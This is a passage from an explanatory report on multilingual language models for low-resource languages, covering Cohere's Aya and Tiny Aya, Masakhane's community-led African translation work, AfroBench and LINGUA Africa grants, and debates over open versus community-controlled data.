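mT0 was also a weak competitor. Its tuning data included many classification tasks with very short answers, and its replies averaged 49 characters, compared with 310 for Aya. Raters often preferred an imperfect Aya answer because it at least addressed the request. They called 15% of comparisons a tie, often because both answers were bad. GPT-4, which the team also used as a judge, called only 3% a tie and favoured Aya more strongly, including in some cases where Aya had made serious errors.

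Aya's knowledge was a clearer weakness. On a multiple-choice exam that ChatGPT had translated into 31 languages, it averaged 37.3%, compared with 31.5% for mT0 and the 25% expected from guessing.

The raters most often complained that Aya repeated itself in loops, drifted off the subject, got facts wrong and chose strange words. Grammar mistakes were especially common in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspect that errors in the translated training data caused much of this, because a translation system tends to repeat the same mistakes in a given language. Even correct translations can contain translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text, and a model trained on enough of it may learn to write that way.

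The Aya experiments don't show how much harm translated text did, but it helped in other ways. A version of Aya trained with more templates and less translated text averaged 75.1 on the four tests above, better than the released model. But when GPT-4 compared the two models' open-ended answers in five languages, it preferred the released model's 47% of the time and the template version's 31%. The translated datasets contained more free-form writing than the templates, and in 2024 there was little other data of that kind in most of the 101 languages.

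### From 101 languages to 23, and back to 70

Cohere's next model, Aya 23, came in versions with 8 and 35 billion parameters and covered only 23 languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) describes the change as a move from breadth to depth, after the team found that adding so many languages was hurting performance. Aya Expanse, released later in 2024, covered the same 23, so speakers of the older model's other 78 languages still had to rely on that model.

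Tiny Aya, released in February 2026, widened coverage again with a much smaller model of 3.35 billion parameters. Cohere says it supports 70 languages, although the published list names 67. That list has 31 European languages and 10 African ones, including Wolof, but no indigenous languages of the Americas.

Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, explain how they tried to keep the larger languages from crowding out the rest. One measure concerns the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into word pieces. A tokenizer built mostly from English text cuts Khmer or Amharic into many tiny fragments, which makes those languages slower to process and harder to learn. The team therefore chose each language's share of the tokenizer's training text with this formula:

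$$w_i=\frac{w_i^{d}\,w_i^{b}}{\sum_n w_n^{d}\,w_n^{b}}$$

Here $w_i^{d}$ is a weight for how much data language *i* has, and $w_i^{b}$ is a weight for its group of languages with the same family and script. The denominator makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose two languages have data weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and group weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the smaller language's share rises from 10% to 31%.

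The team also tried to reduce translationese. It still used machine translation for many of the requests, but picked the better of two newer systems for each language. Another model then rewrote some of the requests to sound more natural and include local references. For part of the data, three larger models each wrote an answer directly in the target language, and Cohere's Command A combined the best parts. This partly avoids English phrasing, but any mistakes the larger models make in Igbo can still end up in Tiny Aya.

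Tiny Aya has a general version, Tiny Aya Global, and three regional ones: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific. To make each regional version, the team tuned a copy of the model on a regional mix of languages and then blended its parameters with those of the general version. When translating from English, the regional versions beat the general one by an average of 5.5 chrF points in South Asian languages and 1.7 in African ones. Some specialisation therefore still helps, most of all where the general model has to divide its capacity among dozens of unrelated languages.

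Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya Global with other small models:

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Google's Gemma 3 4B | Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Translation from English, 66 languages (chrF) | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| Mathematics, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
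| Multiple-choice knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |

The result for mathematics in African languages is the most persuasive, because native speakers had checked the questions. Tiny Aya got about twice as many right as its rivals, though it still got most of them wrong. The open-ended scores are less reliable, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as judge and the team translated the test requests with the same systems it had used for Tiny Aya's training data, which may have given Tiny Aya an advantage. Its lower scores for knowledge and for mathematics overall suggest that balancing performance across languages somewhat reduced its ability, at least at this size.

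Tiny Aya's small size does make it practical where connections are poor. A compressed version is about 2 gigabytes and runs on a phone, though it scores 1.4 points lower than the full version on the open-ended test. The licence is more restrictive than that of Cohere's 2024 model, Aya-101, which businesses can build on freely under Apache 2.0. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* allows only non-commercial use, so a start-up in Lagos that wants to sell a Yoruba tutor based on Tiny Aya would need a separate agreement with Cohere.

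### Independent tests of Tiny Aya

Outside researchers have since tested how evenly Tiny Aya performs across languages. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) measured models' grammar in 101 languages. They gave each model pairs of sentences, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains", and checked whether the model rated the grammatical one as more probable. Guessing would score 50%.

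Tiny Aya's base model scored 97.6% in the seven languages with the most web text and 62.1% in the 36 with the least. Chen and Jumelet conclude that it "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages", despite Cohere's emphasis on balance. The criticism is partly fair, but the bottom group includes languages that Tiny Aya never claimed to support, such as Abkhaz and the extinct Gothic. Scores fell in a similar way for every other model in the study, but Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and official support for only eight languages, scored higher than Tiny Aya in every group except the top one.

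Chen and Jumelet also measured how much grammar a model loses when its developer turns the base model into a chatbot. Their main measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}-0.5}$$

Averaged over languages, Tiny Aya lost the least of six model families, 1.4%, while Google's Gemma 4 lost the most, 30.9%. In percentage points, however, Tiny Aya fell by 2.1 on average, more than Qwen 3.5 or Llama 3. Tiny Aya dropped 4.4 points in the seven languages with the most text and only 0.3 in the 36 with the least, whereas Gemma 4 dropped more than 7 in both groups. Cohere's tuning seems to have largely preserved accuracy in the weaker languages, although at about 62% it had less room to fall.

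Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested whether facts learned in one language carry over to others. They mainly studied how to make models forget facts, so they first trained models on material such as profiles of fictional authors, in one of 27 languages at a time. They then asked about it in 173 other combinations of language and script. They counted a fact as accessible if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 10% and training had raised that probability by at least 5 percentage points.

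By this lenient standard, facts became accessible in 65.3% of the other combinations for Tiny Aya, 65.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, which also covers many languages, and 29.6% for Llama 3. For Tiny Aya, training raised the probability of the right answer by 0.85 in the original language. The gain was 0.49 when only the question was in another language and 0.14 when the answer had to be in that language too. As with translation, the model was better at interpreting a language than writing in it.

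Salamanca and colleagues found that Tiny Aya was generally more accurate when questions were in English than in the local language, even when they were about everyday life in the 16 countries and regions tested. The gaps were widest in Africa and South Asia. Cohere has since drawn on this strength in English. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* describes a version that handles requests in 44 other languages by reasoning in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) starts from the same base model but trains it to reason in the user's own language.

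## What do Masakhane and other community-led projects do differently?

In the BLOOM and Aya projects, speakers of many languages chose text and wrote examples for one large model. In community-led projects, speakers also decide what to build, train the models and judge the results. The best-known example is Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. It grew out of the 2019 session of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine learning school for Africans, and first worked on translation.

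Few people in the field could have done this work from inside a university. In 2018, African institutions accounted for only 5 of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main language technology conferences, according to *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), Masakhane's account of its method and first results.

### The people missing from translation research

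Nekoto and colleagues divide the work of building a translation system into five roles. Content creators write in the language, and translators translate their writing. Curators select and check sentences for a dataset, language technologists train a model on it, and evaluators judge the output. The system's future users create the demand for this work. Between English and French, each role supports the next. Plentiful text leads to good systems, which lead to more translation and more text.

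For many African languages, this cycle breaks in several places. Writers may have no keyboard with the right letters, so they publish little online. Curators who don't know the language can't find good sources or notice when a sentence is paired with the wrong translation. Technologists make do with whatever text exists, most of it religious. Evaluators who can't read the output rely on automatic scores.

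Masakhane used participatory research, in which people without formal research training help carry out the work. The weakest form is crowdsourcing, where participants only supply data, as most of Aya's volunteers did. In the strongest form, participants also help define the problem and interpret the results.

Masakhane set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles. Someone who joined hoping to translate teaching materials could follow a tutorial, train a small model on computers Google lends through a web browser, and then advise writers on what text the model still needed. Experienced researchers from abroad mentored newcomers and learned about the languages from them. Members met online every week, voted on the agenda and published the notes, so people could take part when they had time.

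Within a year the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the network had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but the survey probably missed people who had stopped participating.

Some of the new contacts led directly to data. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped a technologist get its translations, which were officially public but hard to obtain. Nigerian members translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

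### Models for 39 languages, and what speakers made of them

The 2020 project published 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a trained model and its score on a test set. They covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and, in a few cases, into English. Thirty-three participants contributed them, choosing the languages they cared about. Twenty-seven of the target languages belonged to the two lowest classes in Joshi and colleagues' ranking.

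Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, and the test sentences came from the same collection. A good score therefore showed mainly that a model could translate similar text. To test the models on other subjects, 11 members corrected the models' translations of a COVID-19 survey and of TED talks, often with help from family or friends. In ten days they corrected 707 translations in nine languages. The last two columns below compare the machine translations with the corrected versions.

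| From English into | Sentence pairs for training | BLEU on religious text | BLEU on COVID-19 survey, after correction | BLEU on TED talks, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa (first evaluator) | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
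| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

Scoring a model's output against a corrected version inflates the score, because the person correcting starts from the model's wording. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that the output was poor. Dendi's 0.3 means that the corrector kept almost nothing the model wrote.

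The amount of training text predicted the corrected scores better than scores on the religious test did, though not perfectly. Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount, yet their COVID-19 scores were 74 points apart. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects, because the training text mixed them and the evaluator had to choose among them. Evaluators may also have differed in strictness. Two people corrected the same Hausa translations and agreed only modestly about which were bad, and no second person checked the translations in the other languages.

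### What a few thousand good translations can do

Masakhane members and collaborators tested how much text of the right kind it would take to fix models that were trained on religious text and fail elsewhere. They worked with 16 African languages, and *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022) describes how they created news translations for 11 of them. Native speakers picked articles on varied subjects from local news sites in English or French. Professional translators then translated 5,000 to 8,000 sentences per language, which took one to four months. Native speakers checked the results, and everyone involved was paid. For the other five languages, the team used existing collections.

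After the team set aside sentences for testing, most languages had between 2,000 and 7,000 left for training, while Swahili had about 31,000. The team used these sentences to fine-tune (train further) several existing models. The best was a small version of M2M-100, a Meta translation model that already covered 100 languages, including some of the 16.

| From English or French into | BLEU on news before | BLEU on news after |
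|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 20.1 | 26.7 |
| Setswana | 1.1 | 24.7 |
| Igbo | 2.8 | 24.7 |
| isiZulu | 5.6 | 21.0 |
| Hausa | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Yoruba | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| Wolof | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Bambara | not covered | 22.7 |
| Fon | not covered | 7.1 |
| Mossi | not covered | 1.0 |

These are large gains for so little text, but many of the systems were still poor. Nine of the 16 languages stayed below 15 BLEU, and the method barely worked for Mossi, which has 8 million speakers.

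Adelani and colleagues also varied the number of news sentences for Bambara, Igbo and Swahili. In each language, 2,500 were enough for a fine-tuned model to beat one trained from scratch on all the available news and religious text. The result was different for Setswana, which had 870,000 religious sentence pairs. There, a model trained from scratch on all the text scored 28.1, compared with 24.7 for M2M-100 fine-tuned on news alone. On average, the best method was to train on both kinds of text and then on news alone.

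One Bambara example shows why the kind of training text matters. The original sentence meant that a political transition rested on three pillars. A model fine-tuned only on religious text translated it into French meaning "the power of the middle is on three grasshoppers". With news added to its training, the model translated "transition" and "pillars" correctly.

Training on news also improved some translation of other kinds of text. On Wikipedia-style sentences from FLORES, the English-to-Igbo score rose from 2.8 to 19.9 spBLEU, but English-to-Hausa rose only from 2.6 to 4.0, and Swahili-to-English fell slightly.

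This experiment dates from the months before Meta released NLLB-200, which was trained on far more text for many of these languages. But its main lesson still holds: a community that can pay for a few thousand translations can greatly improve an existing model without waiting for a large company to do it.

### How African languages fare in large general-purpose models

Researchers can also use the datasets that Masakhane and others built to test commercial chatbots. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) combined 22 of these datasets into one benchmark, *AfroBench*, which they have since expanded. It covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, including translating, summarising, detecting hate speech and solving school mathematics problems. Coverage is uneven, and 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets.

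A smaller version compares English with 14 African languages on seven tasks. The newest models in it date from spring 2025.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 2 27B (open) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B (open) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |

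The gap between English and African-language scores narrowed for both model families with more than one model in the table. Gemma improved by 9 points in African languages while its English score hardly changed. GPT's gap shrank mostly because its English score fell, but that fall may be a scoring error, since the benchmark seems to parse some models' answers incorrectly. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored 11.2% in English on a four-option exam, where guessing would get 25%.

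The gap also depended on the task. GPT-4.1 was only 3 points worse in African languages at recognising what a user wants, such as freezing a bank account, but 22 points worse at mathematics. Scores were higher in languages with more text on the web, with Swahili the highest and Wolof the lowest.

Ojo and colleagues also compared the chatbots with smaller models trained for a single task. Where training data existed, the specialised models averaged 70.4, which was 11.5 points higher than the best general-purpose model in the full benchmark. As of that test, making a good dataset for a language was still worthwhile.

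However, averages over 14 languages can hide large differences between them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, June 2026) compared translation from English into two West African languages: Hausa, which has about 58 million speakers, and Fongbe (called Fon in other studies), which has 2.3 million. Three raters per language scored 50 sentences from each system on a five-point scale.

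| System | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

The Hausa range in the paper's summary, 4.0 to 4.5, leaves out Gemini. Even so, the Hausa translations were mostly usable and the Fongbe ones were not. The best system for Fongbe was the worst for Hausa, so a developer can't choose a model for one African language by testing it on another. The models tested were relatively cheap ones from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models may do better.

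Two automatic metrics, BERTScore and COMET, failed to detect the problem. Both are meant to compare meanings instead of counting matching words, and both depend on a language model that turns text into vectors. That model produced nearly identical vectors for different texts, with an average similarity above 0.99 in both languages. As a result, BERTScore gave every system between 0.83 and 0.88, whether the translations were good or useless. COMET ranked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B highest for Fongbe, even though Qwen's output had done so badly on other measures that the researchers hadn't asked anyone to rate it.

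The simpler scores, BLEU and chrF++, correctly ranked Gemini first for Fongbe. But for Hausa they ranked Claude first, while the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini.

The reference translations were another weak point. They came from text mined from the web, and one "Fongbe" sentence was Chinese written in Latin letters. Hausa and Fongbe look almost equally well supplied, with 992,000 and 915,000 mined sentence pairs. A Fongbe speaker who looked at the pairs would have seen that they weren't, just as native speakers found the mistakes in FLORES-200.

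### From volunteers to grants

Volunteers corrected Masakhane's first translations. Larger projects need money for salaries and computers, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, based in Kenya, now funds the network's work. Its pilot call for projects in 2025 drew 93 applications from 22 countries, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026). Another call in January 2026 included funding for testing AI in everyday African settings instead of laboratories, and for datasets that combine images, text and speech in 40 languages.

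The Hub's next programme, LINGUA Africa, opened in May 2026 with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. iAfrica reported that projects could receive up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits. More than 800 applications arrived from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). In August, the organisers announced the 26 winners, about one in thirty applications, at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos. The Hub gives some winners computing credits but no cash.

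The projects listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Uganda's Makerere University is recording speech about maternal and child health in five languages. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, is adapting speech technology to four Hausa dialects, and a technical college in Arusha is building a dataset of Tanzanian Sign Language. Another project is collecting speech in Ghomálá', a Cameroonian language that reached only 2.9 BLEU in Adelani and colleagues' experiment. Twenty-one of the 26 winning organisations are listed under African countries.

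Many of the projects concentrate on speech, and the Fongbe study gives a good reason to. Its volunteers rated their spoken Fongbe at 4.6 out of 5 but their written Fongbe at 2.0, because schools rarely teach the written language. A text-only chatbot would be of limited use to them even if its Fongbe were perfect.

It is too early to say whether the grants will work. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* lists several earlier large investments, including the Lacuna Fund and Mozilla's Common Voice, for which volunteers record speech.

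### Adding African pages to the web

Most model developers will never use a small, carefully made dataset if they can download text from the web instead. AfirkaLLM, a University of Pretoria project to build models for 40 African languages, has therefore tried to get more African text into the Common Crawl web archive. Its organisers recruited 85 contributors in 19 countries, who chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages for the archive's software to visit.

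Data Science for Social Impact, the lab behind the project, reported that Common Crawl's next collection, in late 2025, contained 343,000 more African-language pages. The number of pages nearly quadrupled in Setswana and rose by 160% in Luganda. Some of the growth might have happened anyway, because each crawl visits a different selection of sites, but chance is unlikely to explain such large increases in the languages that contributors had worked on.

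The lab then shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl and kept the 109,062 that two language identification tools both identified as being in the same African language. This filter removes a lot of rubbish, but probably also some real pages in languages that either tool recognises badly.

The lab combined these pages with existing open collections, then removed duplicates and very short documents. This left 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, less than 1% of what a large general-purpose model trains on. Five languages make up two-thirds of the text, and Afrikaans and Swahili alone make up about half. Another 173 languages have under a million tokens each, which is only a few megabytes and far too little to train even a small language model. AfirkaLLM's training experiments rebalance the data to try to keep the largest languages from dominating, but this can't supply text that nobody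 has written or put online.

### Who benefits from open data?

Masakhane and AfirkaLLM share most of what they make, and LINGUA Africa also favours open datasets. Critics often object that this mainly helps companies with enough computing power to use the data. In their view, speakers supply the text, a company in California trains a model on it, and the speakers then pay to use the model. Funding from Microsoft and Google does little to settle this concern, since both companies sell AI services.

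Defenders of open release can point to Adelani and colleagues' results, which needed a few thousand sentences and a model small enough for a university to train. Closed data would have stopped other African researchers from building on that work. Nekoto and colleagues found that existing African datasets were hard to find because many were in closed journals or had never been digitised. And if a company uses open data to improve its chatbot's Igbo, Igbo speakers also benefit, even if the company gains more.

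Paying people is a partial answer. It is fairer than relying on volunteers, and it lets people who can't afford to work for free take part. But a translator who is paid a one-time fee has no share in what a company later earns from the translations and no say in how the company uses them.

Some communities have therefore chosen to keep control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and has declined to release them openly. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship, allows outside use only for projects that respect Māori values and return benefits to Māori people.

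The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed at the University of Pretoria, sets different terms depending on where users are. Those in Africa and other developing countries can work with the data on open terms. Users elsewhere have to agree on a benefit for the community that produced it, such as money or access to what they build.

Negotiating such licences takes time, and a developer who needs text in 40 languages may skip the one whose data comes with conditions. The licences are also hard to enforce. Ojo and colleagues couldn't establish whether the models they tested had been trained on AfroBench's datasets, because companies disclose so little about their training data. A community would have the same difficulty proving that a company had used its recordings. Te Hiku's approach avoids part of this problem, since a company can't easily train on recordings it has never received, but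 it requires a community with the skills and money to build the technology itself.
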